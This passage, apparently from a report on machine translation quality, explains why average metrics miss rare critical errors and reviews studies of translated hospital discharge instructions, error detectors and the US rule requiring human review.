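If an error occurs in a share p of all segments, the chance that a random test of n segments contains no example of it is:

chance of missing it = (1 − p)^n

For an error that occurs once in 10,000 segments, this gives:

| Segments in the test | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| 400 | 96% |
| 2,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

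WMT's roughly 400 ratings per system often include two for the same segment, so even 96% is too optimistic for that test. A local test in one hospital would usually be smaller still, so it would be unfair to call this a flaw of WMT.

The last row also shows how much checking a strong assurance takes. To be 95% confident that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 segments, a buyer must check about 30,000 segments (3 divided by the rate) and find no errors of that kind. At the speed of WMT's English-to-Estonian raters, that would take roughly 700 hours for one system. Comparing two systems takes even more checking. An evaluator needs more than 200,000 segments from each to tell a rate of two in 10,000 from a rate of one in 10,000, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

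All this assumes that errors are scattered at random, and often they aren't. A system that confuses two drug names may do so every time, and a test that doesn't include those names won't reveal the error, however long the test is. Translating thirty thousand news sentences without an error is therefore weak evidence that a system will translate prescriptions correctly.

### Errors that metrics miss

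A test may also contain the dangerous segment and still miss the error, because the metric gives the translation a good score. Researchers look for such blind spots with contrastive tests, which check whether a metric scores a correct translation higher than a wrong one. In *ACES*, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) assembled such tests for 68 kinds of accuracy problem, from altered characters to mistakes that take knowledge of the world to spot. They advised metric developers to give more weight to the source and less to wording shared with the reference.

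An early worry about COMET was that it overlooked wrong numbers and names. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) used COMET to choose among many machine-generated versions of each translation. If COMET overlooks a type of error, that error should turn up too often in the chosen versions. Wrong numbers and names did, in both English-to-German and German-to-English translation, and training COMET on artificial examples of these errors didn't fully fix the problem.

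COMET's design may be the cause. It converts each text into numbers separately, so "15" and "50" may be hard to tell apart by the time it compares the texts. In *The Inside Story*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) compared COMET with UniTE, a metric that processes the sentences together. They created 2,610 faulty translations by inserting false material into good Chinese-to-English translations or corrupting a negation, name or number. They then calculated which words had influenced each score most. With both metrics, this method located inserted material most easily. It often missed the wrong negation, name or number with COMET, and did better with UniTE. This evidence is indirect, since it shows which words influenced a score, not how far the score fell.

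Real examples can be harder to interpret than artificial ones. Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024) started *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* with 20,000 Arabic tweets that human annotators had checked for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts. They ran the tweets through Google Translate and used a program to find cases where those signs had disappeared in English. Among these they found about 2,200 mistranslations and judged about 800 of them critical. In one tweet, the writer says they really want to commit suicide, but the English translation is "I really don't want to". The Arabic contains a word that normally means "no" but here adds emphasis.

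BERTScore, a metric that compares the meanings of words in the output and a corrected version, averaged 0.91 out of 1 on the critical errors. Such a high score for bad translations partly reflects the scale, since raw BERTScore values tend to bunch near the top, and a rescaled version averaged only 0.51. An average over bad translations also can't show how well a metric separates them from good ones. The paper is therefore better evidence that these errors occur than that BERTScore misses them. It also cites the deletion experiment as if the translation system had dropped the characters, but they were missing from the source.

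Newer metrics also miss some kinds of error. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) made 1,031 pairs of translations that differ by a single error. Specialists in Classical Chinese chose the types of error, such as turning a duke into a king. The table shows how much each metric's score fell for some of these types. GEMBA prompts a GPT model to rate translations.

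| Error | chrF | COMET | MetricX-24 | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject left out | −0.18 | +0.15 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Wrong pronoun | −0.32 | +0.04 | +1.13 | +0.34 |
| Wrong word | −0.36 | −0.17 | +0.28 | +0.87 |
| Wrong tense | −0.39 | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Wrong title or rank | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Modern Chinese instead of English | +2.55 | +2.08 | −1.27 | +1.06 |

The figures are relative to each metric's average reaction. Quinjica and colleagues read a negative value as a preference for the faulty translation, but it may only mean that the score fell by less than usual. chrF, for example, reacts so strongly to Chinese characters that everything else falls below its average. Still, the figures show that the metrics have different weaknesses. MetricX-24 handles omissions and pronouns well but reacted least to text in the wrong language, which any reader would notice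 at once. GEMBA handles wrong words well but hardly reacts to a missing subject. None of the four did well on tense and rank. All the metrics passed a cruder test in which the bad translation was unrelated to the source or had its words shuffled, so they would probably have caught the peacekeeping phrase.

Names are still difficult for translation systems as well as metrics. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) reports on 13 language models that translated questions full of names from English into Korean. Annotators checked 50 translations from each model and found errors in 459 of the 650, including 266 with a wrong name. Which model ranked first depended on the measure. OpenAI's o1 had the best BLEU score, o1-mini the best COMET score and Gemini 1.5 Pro the best score on a measure designed for names, while the annotators found the fewest errors in Grok 2's translations.

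*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for negation. Six open language models almost always kept negative sentences negative and positive ones positive when translating between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Because of earlier reports that metrics misjudge negation, the researchers used a language model to check whether it was preserved, and used COMET and chrF only for general quality. The test used 216 sentences in each language, chosen because they can be negated in a standard way. It shows that plain negation is no longer a common problem for these models, but the sample is too small to rule out rare failures and excludes unusual constructions like the emphatic "no" in the Arabic tweet.

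### How often language models hallucinate

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and Tianjin University, tested 17 language models for hallucinations, meaning fluent output with little or no basis in the source. Rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to about 58%, with one small model at 84%. Slator told the translation industry in *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* that even top models "continue to hallucinate frequently". Such press reports can give the impression that a third or more of all translations contain a hallucination.

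These percentages depend on how the team chose the test sentences. They took 4.07 million English sentences and had four models translate each into one of 11 languages, which produced about 16 million translations. Three other language models checked these for hallucinations, and professional linguists reviewed the cases that at least two of the three had flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, and the source texts of these became the test. Every sentence in it had therefore already made at least one of the four models hallucinate. GPT-4o-mini was one of the four, so its own hallucinations helped determine which sentences were in the test, on which it then failed a third of the time.

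Dividing the 5,435 hallucinations by 16 million translations gives a rate of 0.03%, or one in 3,000. This is probably too low, because the count leaves out any that the language models overlooked. The team's own figures, broken down by text length, peak at about 0.24% for texts of fewer than 50 characters. Either way, the ordinary rate is more than a hundred times lower than the headline rates. One in 3,000 is still worrying, because a service that translates a million segments a day would produce more than 300 hallucinations in that time.

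The team also defined hallucination broadly, to include text in the wrong language, untranslated text and endless repetition, which readers can usually spot. Wrong-language output made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations. Invented details, which are harder to notice, made up 69% of those from Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max. In one example from the paper, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence saying the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

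The same models hallucinated on almost none of the sentences in older collections, which researchers had built from the failures of earlier systems. The Alibaba collection will probably become outdated in the same way, since all 17 models date from 2025 or before. It is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate how often a current model hallucinates.

Fluent additions can also be very small. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes cases from Language Weaver, the translation company RWS's MT business. In one, an English warning about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became a Dutch sentence that named North Korea. The guess may well have been right, and a human translator might add the name to help readers, but a diplomat would want to know that the original didn't contain it. The company's quality estimation system had rated as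 good some translations with such additions that human annotators called only adequate.

Hallucinations are common in some languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) looked at language models translating into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. All the models hallucinated frequently, and their translations of medical conversations were often entirely invented. The poor quality is visible in the averages, as the lowest-scoring systems had BLEU scores of only about 10 out of 100. Averages are misleading mainly where a system is good enough for people to trust it.

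Even in a well-translated text, critical errors can cluster in a few places. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) had experts check three commercial models' translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. In passages full of rare technical terms, critical errors were common even when the rest of the translation was adequate. These terms concerned body parts, diseases and the properties of substances, which a historian of medicine would most want translated correctly.

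### Looking for dangerous errors on purpose

One remedy is to search very large amounts of output for particular errors, without relying on human raters or reference translations. In *SALTED*, Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022) wrote detectors for seven kinds of error: wrong physical units, currencies, large-number words such as "million", web addresses and numerical values, missing content, and hallucinations. The detector for units uses a table of permitted translations. If the English has "feet" after a number and the German contains none of the permitted words for feet, the detector flags the translation.

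Only 72 of 100 alarms from the first version of this detector were correct, partly because it flagged free translations of idioms like "missed by a mile". After the team restricted it to units that follow a number, 94 of 100 were correct, and after some corrections to the table, all 100 were. The team chose to let the detector miss many errors so that people could trust the alarms it did raise.

In January 2021, the researchers translated 100,000 English sentences into German with three commercial systems. The detectors found 318 errors from Google, 54 from Amazon and 25 from Microsoft. This isn't a neutral ranking, because the researchers work for Microsoft, and a company that builds such detectors has a head start in removing the errors they find. A test of 2,000 sentences would have contained about six of Google's errors, and a BLEU score would not have revealed them.

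The team also trained one system on all the available data and another on a cleaned version. The first had the better BLEU score, but on a million sentences it left out content, hallucinated, and got numbers and currencies wrong more often than the second. This is stronger evidence against relying on average scores than the deletion experiment, because the sentences were intact and there were far more of them.

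Detectors based on language models can check for a wider range of errors but raise more false alarms. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested them on three sets of English-to-German translations labelled for critical errors. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. A version of GPT-4o-mini with extra training scored 0.94 on a set with mostly artificial errors and 0.92 on WMT data from 2022. On WMT data from 2021, where the changes in meaning are subtler, it scored only 0.51, which was still the best result of any model. Newer models may do better, but the gap is a reason to distrust detectors whose good results come only from artificial errors.

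The rarity of critical errors makes the problem worse. Half of the translations in the artificial set contained one, as did 5.5% of the 2022 development set. Suppose instead that only one segment in 10,000 has a critical error, and that a detector catches 90% of these errors but wrongly flags 1% of good translations. In a million segments, it would find 90 of the 100 critical errors and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. A hospital might accept that if a translator can check the flagged sentences quickly. But the detector would be useless for counting errors, which is why Raunak and colleagues insisted on precision.

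The same trade-off applies to small additions. Vasileva and Sim tried a program that matches the words of a translation with those of the source and flags runs of at least two or three unmatched words. Flagging single words would catch too many harmless differences, so the program misses single invented words. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided nearly 351,000 translations in 38 language pairs in which professional translators marked hallucinations. With 8,000 to 10,000 examples per pair, developers can at least measure these trade-offs properly.

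Test suites address the sampling problem by including more sentences where a critical error could occur. In *Quality Fit for Purpose*, Cabeça, Buchicchio and colleagues (2023) built suites for "business-critical errors" in eight language pairs and four categories of error. They partly automated the checking of results, and tested quality estimation systems as well as translation systems. A company may use quality estimation to decide which translations a person should see, so a translation error it misses reaches the customer.

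The gain in efficiency can be enormous. Suppose one in 200 segments contains a dose, and a system gets 2% of doses wrong. The overall rate is:

0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

A random test of 2,000 segments will probably contain none of these errors, but a test of 2,000 sentences with doses should produce about 40, or 2%. The evaluator can then multiply that 2% by the share of sentences with doses in the real workload to estimate how often the error will occur overall. Without this step, a test suite can mislead in the same way as the Alibaba percentages.

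Test suites can check only for dangerous errors that someone has anticipated, and few people would anticipate "breastfeeding" being translated as "peacekeeping". The Galen study suggests an easy way to widen the search, which is to use word frequencies to find rare terms and have an expert check those passages first. This would miss reversals of meaning in everyday language, so a random sample is still worth checking.

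Reporting the worst cases beside the average would be the easiest change, since WMT and others already publish every rated segment. A useful report would give the number of critical errors and the number of segments checked, and print the errors themselves. If it found zero critical errors in 2,000 segments, it would also give the upper limit on the error rate, about one in 670, so that buyers wouldn't mistake the zero for a guarantee. The worst score alone would be a poor substitute. It tends to get worse as a test gets longer, so it can only be used to compare systems on the same texts. WMT's ratings are also so inconsistent that the lowest score may be the annotator's mistake.

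Someone also has to decide which errors are critical, and that depends on where people will use the translation. Raunak and colleagues found that Google's German translation of a sentence about pupils who had to stay 6 feet apart changed the distance to 6 metres. The pupils would still have been safe, but the same mistake on a sign giving the height of a low bridge could kill a driver.

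## Hospital discharge instructions judged by clinical harm

Patients leaving a hospital usually get written instructions about their medicines, follow-up appointments and the symptoms that mean they should return. A translation of these instructions is fit for purpose if the patient, or a sick child's parents, can follow it safely. Medical researchers who test machine translation for this purpose therefore assess how much harm an error could do, as well as the usual criteria of adequacy and fluency.

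Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, judged machine translations by clinical harm, using instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. They also had professionals translate the same texts, and the professionals made harmful errors too.

### How the Seattle study measured harm

The team selected 34 instructions from 2023 and 2024 that covered a range of diagnoses. They ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, and 27 of the 34 consisted of template text. A professional translation company and an MT system each translated them into the hospital's four main languages after English: Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. For scoring, the team divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words.

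The study used Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated MT system. The hospital's language staff had preferred it to a large language model in a small trial, and the hospital's computing specialists worried that a language model would hallucinate. The team also tried to adapt the system to medical language by giving it documents that professionals had already translated, including 1,917 in Spanish. Microsoft didn't offer this option for Somali. In another small trial, adaptation improved only the Vietnamese translations, so the study used the adapted version for Vietnamese and the standard version for the other languages.

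Two professional translators per language, who hadn't worked on the translations themselves, scored the sections. They could see the English text but not whether a person or a machine had translated it. The same translator always scored both versions of an instruction. Each section got a score from 1 to 5 for fluency, adequacy, meaning (which includes connotations) and the severity of its errors. The severity scale, with examples from the study, works like this:

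| Score | Expected effect | Original text | Error in the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | Check that the nasogastric tube is in the right place before feeding | "Test tube" instead of "nasogastric tube" |
| 2 | Impairs care | Expect "changes in sensation" after surgery | "Changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | Call the cardiologist if the patient is limping | "Limping" is unintelligible |
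| 4 | Unclear effect | Call the doctor about lethargy | "Excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | No effect | Call the orthopaedic resident on call | "On call" is missing |

Martos and colleagues describe errors scored 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. When the translators weren't sure how an error would affect care, two paediatricians rescored it.

Some of the worst errors look less odd than the test tube. One translation kept the sentence "I do not feel good" from a child's treatment plan but left out the next one, about taking rescue medicine to keep from getting worse. It also scored 1. A parent who reads only the translation cannot tell that anything is missing.

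### Average scores and harmful sections

The machine's Chinese translations averaged 4.23 out of 5 for adequacy, but 52% of the sections contained a clinically impactful error, compared with 20% of those translated by professionals.

| Language | Adequacy, machine | Adequacy, professional | Sections with impactful errors, machine | Sections with impactful errors, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
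| Spanish | 4.61 | 4.70 | 7% | 7% |
| Chinese | 4.23 | 4.72 | 52% | 20% |
| Vietnamese | 3.82 | 4.36 | 41% | 14% |
| Somali | 2.59 | 4.45 | 92% | 13% |

A 60-word section with one wrong word can still score high on adequacy because it keeps nearly all of the original information, even if it now instructs parents to check a test tube. The machine's Chinese translations scored higher on adequacy than its Vietnamese ones but had more harmful sections. Different people scored the two languages, so the Chinese scorers may have been stricter about harm.

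The Chinese machine translations averaged only 3.31 for meaning and 3.45 for severity, so anyone who looked at all four average scores would have seen that something was wrong. But a hospital can't tell how many sections are dangerous even from the average for severity. It needs the share of sections that score below a fixed threshold.

The Spanish results were much better. The team treated the machine as no worse than the professionals if it was clearly less than 0.2 points behind. It passed this test for adequacy and severity, narrowly missed it for meaning, and failed it for fluency, where it scored 3.82 against the professionals' 4.20. This pattern is acceptable for discharge instructions, where clumsy wording is less of a problem than mistranslation, but it would be a poor result for a novel.

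The 52% figure for Chinese is the share of sections with errors that scorers thought might delay care or directly harm a child, so it doesn't measure how many sections would injure a child. The study didn't track what happened to patients after discharge. Most of the severity scores came from translators, who may be worse than doctors at predicting the medical consequences of an error.

### From sections to whole documents

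Parents take home a whole document, and one dangerous error in it may be enough to cause harm. The 34 instructions had 148 sections, or about 4.4 each. If errors were independent of one another, the share of documents with at least one clinically impactful error would be:

share of documents = 1 − (1 − share of sections)^4.4

For Spanish, 7% of machine-translated sections contained an error that might affect the child's care. If errors occurred independently, a document of average length, 4.4 sections, would have a 1 − 0.93^4.4, or about 27%, chance of containing at least one. The study found such errors in 8 of the 34 machine-translated documents (23.5%). Almost a quarter of Spanish-speaking families could therefore go home with such an error, even though 93% of sections had none.

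| Translation | Sections affected | Documents affected, expected | Documents affected, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, machine | 7% | 27% | 24% |
| Spanish, professional | 7% | 27% | 12% |
| Chinese, machine | 52% | 96% | 88% |
| Chinese, professional | 20% | 63% | 59% |
| Vietnamese, machine | 41% | 90% | 82% |
| Vietnamese, professional | 14% | 49% | 38% |
| Somali, machine | 92% | 100% | 97% |
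| Somali, professional | 13% | 46% | 32% |

The observed figures are all lower than the expected ones, partly because a few long documents contain many of the errors. Errors also tend to cluster within a document, for example when a translator gets a term wrong and repeats the mistake throughout the text.

In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each had ten affected sections, but the machine's were spread over eight documents and the professionals' over four. The machine's errors would therefore have reached twice as many families, a difference in safety that does not show up in the section counts. With only 34 documents, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it affects the study's most encouraging result and would be worth checking with a larger sample.

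The risk also grows with length. At 7% per section, an instruction with 20 sections would have a 77% chance of containing a clinically impactful error. Patients with complicated conditions probably get the longest instructions, and a mistake may also harm them most. To limit such errors to 1% of documents of average length, a system could make one in only about one section in 440.

Counting documents has its own drawbacks. A document with one error that might delay care counts the same as a document with five dangerous ones. Some errors, such as a statement that surgery will change a child's poetry, may do little damage because few parents will believe them. A hospital that tests a system should probably look at both counts and then read the errors.

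### Why earlier studies found less harm

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 emergency department discharge instructions, containing 647 sentences, through Google Translate. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Fifteen of the Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 of the Chinese ones (8%) contained an error that could cause significant harm.

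Part of the gap between 8% and Seattle's 52% arises because the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of sections, which are longer and have more room for errors. Khoong and colleagues' instructions had about 6.5 sentences each, so by the same formula, roughly 14% of the Spanish documents and 41% of the Chinese ones would contain harmful errors. These estimates are still well below the 24% and 88% that Martos and colleagues observed.

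The definition of harm may explain some of the remaining difference. Khoong and colleagues classified harm as clinically nonsignificant, clinically significant or life-threatening. In one Spanish translation, an instruction to return if you "pass out" became something like "if it happens outside", and the clinicians called the error nonsignificant. In Seattle, an unintelligible word for "limping" in a similar list of warning signs counted as clinically impactful because it could delay care.

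The studies also differed in how they judged translations. Khoong and colleagues had bilingual translators put the Spanish and Chinese back into English, and clinicians compared this with the original English, while the Seattle translators read the Chinese directly. Clinicians are well placed to judge medical risk, but they couldn't see whether the translation was hard to read, and the translators who put it back into English may have unintentionally tidied up confusing passages. The true risk could well lie between the two studies' estimates.

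One doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", which in medical English means to stop taking it for now. The Spanish translation was an instruction to keep the medicine, and the Chinese was an instruction to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening. The English sentence has no difficult words, so a doctor who tried to write simply for the machine might still write one like it.

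Other errors came from the doctors' typing mistakes. "You have a low back stain" should have said "strain", and Google Translate turned the stain into a patch in Spanish and a spot in Chinese. An English reader would have guessed what the doctor meant. Potentially harmful errors occurred in 8% of all sentences translated into Chinese, but in 25% of those whose English had spelling or grammar mistakes. Seattle's templates presumably had fewer such mistakes, which should have helped its MT system, so the source texts are unlikely to explain why the Seattle study found more harm.

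To address this problem, *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* suggests having a language model clean up messy or jargon-heavy notes before it translates them. The cleanup could introduce new errors, but doctors can check the revised English if they see it before translation, even though most can't check the Chinese.

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues worked with 20 bilingual community volunteers in the Los Angeles area, none of whom worked in health care or as linguists. The volunteers read Google's translations of 20 common instructions and explained in English what they meant. The researchers recorded whether each translation kept the original meaning, and a doctor or nurse practitioner rated the severity of any error.

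The translations preserved the meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. In an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain, one Armenian translation replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile". A Chinese translation replaced Coumadin, a blood thinner, with soybeans. The first Farsi worksheet was illegible because the text ran from left to right, which a metric comparing words might not detect.

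The results for Spanish and Chinese are very close to Khoong and colleagues' 92% and 81%. Taira and colleagues see this as a sign that ordinary speakers and professionals judge translations alike. That is possible, but the match could be a coincidence, because one study used stock phrases and the other used notes that doctors had typed for particular patients. The Armenian figure is less precise than it looks, because it comes from two people reading the same 20 phrases. Most of the volunteers had lived in the United States for many years and knew English well, so a recent immigrant might have understood less.

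Raters disagree even when they use the same scale. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, had linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rate translations in six languages. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.77 for Armenian and only 0.50 to 0.61 for the other languages. Harm rates from different hospitals therefore can't be compared directly.

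This is why the professional translations in the Seattle study are useful. If the Chinese scorers were unusually strict, they were strict with both versions, so the difference between 52% and 20% is more trustworthy than either figure alone. Martos and colleagues admit that the scorers may sometimes have recognised the machine's style, but this alone seems very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

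### Results for language models

Azure AI Translator is a conventional MT system, and language models may do better. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. Accuracy was lower for Russian, at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google, according to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care. At most 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. Khoong and Fernandez worked on both this study and the 2019 one, so the improvement in Chinese is probably real, though the texts may have differed in difficulty.

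*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on instructions for abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. A professional medical translator for each language rated the Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese versions. ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in three of their 12 translations, two Albanian and one Portuguese.

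The average quality scores were much closer together, at 3.79 for ChatGPT-4, 3.60 for Copilot and 3.50 for Google Translate. As in Seattle, the averages made the difference in harm look small. However, the study used only four instructions. ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors in 12 translations, but its true rate of harmful errors could still be above 20%.

ChatGPT-4 also made errors, though none was judged clinically harmful. In Albanian, it mistranslated a diagnosis and left the word "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate". Google Translate had trouble with "dates" in the instruction about pregnancy, and in Albanian it translated the word as "appointments".

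The translators also objected to some passages that a general test would probably have marked as correct. For example, all three tools translated the names of medicines, when they should have left them in English so that patients in Massachusetts could find them at a pharmacy. Google Translate also replaced an English medical acronym with the Portuguese one. That might have suited a Brazilian doctor, but Brazilian patients don't recognise such acronyms.

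*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 on a larger sample, 100 real instructions from a Boston hospital. Two doctors and two medical interpreters judged the Spanish translations as whole documents. The average severity score was 5.0 out of 5. One reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* as a translation of "concussion", but the team decided it was one of several acceptable terms.

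This is an impressive result, and the test used the unit that patients actually receive. The team had also refined its instructions to the model on other notes from the same hospital beforehand, as a careful hospital would. But Seattle's professionals made clinically impactful errors in 4 of 34 Spanish documents, and Claude made none in 100. Either Claude was considerably safer than those professionals or the Boston reviewers were more lenient, and we can't tell which because the team didn't include any human translations in the same test.

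| Study | System | Source texts | Who judged harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoong and colleagues | Google Translate | 100 emergency instructions | Clinicians, from a backtranslation | Potential harm in 2% of Spanish and 8% of Chinese sentences |
| Taira and colleagues | Google Translate | 20 stock phrases | Clinicians, from volunteers' explanations | Meaning lost in 6% (Spanish) to 45% (Armenian) of ratings |
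| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator | 34 children's hospital instructions | Translators, with paediatricians for doubtful cases | Impactful errors in 7% (Spanish) to 92% (Somali) of sections |
| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate | 4 emergency instructions | Translators | Potential harm in 0, 3 and 3 of 12 documents |
| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100 emergency instructions | Doctors and interpreters | No unacceptable errors in 100 Spanish documents |

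Clinical studies also appear long after the systems they test. Wu and colleagues used the versions available in September 2024, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from the same year. The models a hospital could choose in late 2026 are probably better, perhaps much better. That is a good reason to test them, but not to assume they are safe in Somali.

### What machine translation should be compared with

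In the Seattle study, professional translations had clinically impactful errors in 12% of the Spanish documents and 59% of the Chinese ones. Even if the scorers were strict, a hospital that requires machine translation to be error-free is setting a standard that its human translators don't meet.

Professional translation is also slow. Martos and colleagues write that a translation may arrive within 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but usually takes several days. By then the patient has gone home and may already have taken the wrong dose. Little of this delay comes from translating. In Brewster and colleagues' study, translators needed about 17 minutes for texts averaging 75 words. The rest of the time presumably goes into sending requests, finding a translator and returning the text, so faster translation won't help much unless the hospital speeds up those steps too.

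Many patients never get a translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their instructions in that language. For the rest, the realistic alternative to MT may be instructions in English. Khoong told Kurtzman, who reported on the 2019 study for the University of California, that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all".

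That seems right for Spanish but much more doubtful for Somali, where the Seattle system made clinically impactful errors in 33 of 34 documents. People who can't read an English page know they need help, and may ask a relative or call the hospital. A page in their own language gives them less reason to ask. Better MT could also do the most good in languages like Somali, because hospitals have far fewer translators and translated materials for them than for Spanish.

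Hospitals can also use an interpreter. Taira and colleagues recommend giving patients the English text, having an interpreter explain it over the phone, and asking patients to repeat the instructions in their own words. This reveals misunderstandings immediately, but leaves patients with nothing they can read at home if they forget the details. Khoong and colleagues suggest combining the methods. Patients read the machine translation while the clinician goes through the instructions with them, then take it home with the English original and a warning about possible errors. A neighbour who reads English could then notice that the patient should stop taking the kidney medicine.

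Human editing of machine translation is the most promising alternative for written text. Brewster and colleagues compared three ways of translating 20 discharge instructions from a children's hospital: ChatGPT-4o alone, professional translators, and professionals who corrected ChatGPT-4o's output.

| Language | Time to translate from scratch | Time to correct the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 18.0 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
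| Armenian | 13.0 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Bengali | 13.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Chinese | 18.8 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Somali | 21.0 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| Spanish | 16.5 minutes | 9.0 minutes |

Raters preferred the corrected translations 46.5% of the time and the professionals' own translations 28.4%. In Armenian, ChatGPT-4o's output averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, but the corrected version scored 3.9, above the professionals' 3.6. The correction took almost as long as a new translation, as one would expect from such a poor draft.

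ChatGPT-4o did about as badly in Somali as in Armenian, yet the Somali editors finished in less than four minutes. Raters gave the edited translations lower scores for adequacy and fluency than the professional translations, but similar scores for meaning and severity. The editors may have been unusually efficient, but they may also have trusted the draft too much. A hospital that relies on human review should therefore check the edited translations too, at least for languages that the machine translates poorly.

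None of these studies tested whether real patients acted safely after reading a translation. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal to make this the standard, by asking whether patients can identify safe behaviour after reading their discharge instructions. Such a test would also catch translations that are correct but too difficult. It would be harder to run than an expert rating, especially in languages with few local speakers, but it would measure much more directly whether the instructions serve their purpose. Families may also prefer a rough translation now or a better one later, and Martos and colleagues warn hospitals not to guess which.

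### The US rule on human review

Federal law limits American hospitals' discretion over these questions. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) prohibits discrimination on grounds such as national origin in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a detailed rule on how to apply it. The National Health Law Program's *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (2025) explains that hospitals and others covered by the rule must take reasonable steps to give people with limited English "meaningful access" to care. The requirement also covers companions with limited English, such as the parents of a sick child.

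The current text, in the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, allows MT but requires a qualified human translator to review it in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Discharge instructions nearly always meet at least one of these conditions, and "Hold the kidney medicine" arguably meets all of them. Brewster and colleagues suggest that unreviewed MT may be permissible for low-risk tasks like scheduling appointments, if it has proved reliable in that language. But even the risk of a scheduling message depends on its content, since a patient who arrives for surgery on the wrong day has lost access to care.

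The rule applies no matter how well a system scores. A hospital that follows Carreras Tartak and colleagues and uses Claude for Spanish still needs a translator to review the instructions, even though the study found nothing that needed correcting. The rule depends on what the text is for, and a high average score on other texts can't show that this one is safe.

The rule also requires language help to be "accurate and timely", so a hospital can't wait for a perfect translation if it would arrive after the patient needs it. Correcting a machine's draft is an obvious way to meet both requirements. But the section on language access sets no limit on errors and doesn't say how thorough the review must be, so a hospital could comply on paper with a reviewer who barely reads the text.

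In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule, but only where they extended protection against sex discrimination to gender identity. The section on language access isn't among the affected provisions, and the other provisions remain in force, according to the official notice in the Federal Register (2026). HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against national origin discrimination.

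The following month, HHS (2026) weakened a related protection under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law that also covers national origin. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the department removed the provisions against practices that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory purpose. Giving every patient English instructions might be one such practice. The change may make complaints about language harder to bring under Title VI, but the requirement to review MT is part of the separate Section 1557 rule. That requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026, and it appears to remain in force in December 2026, as there is no sign of a later amendment.

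## Physicians deciding whether to use a translation

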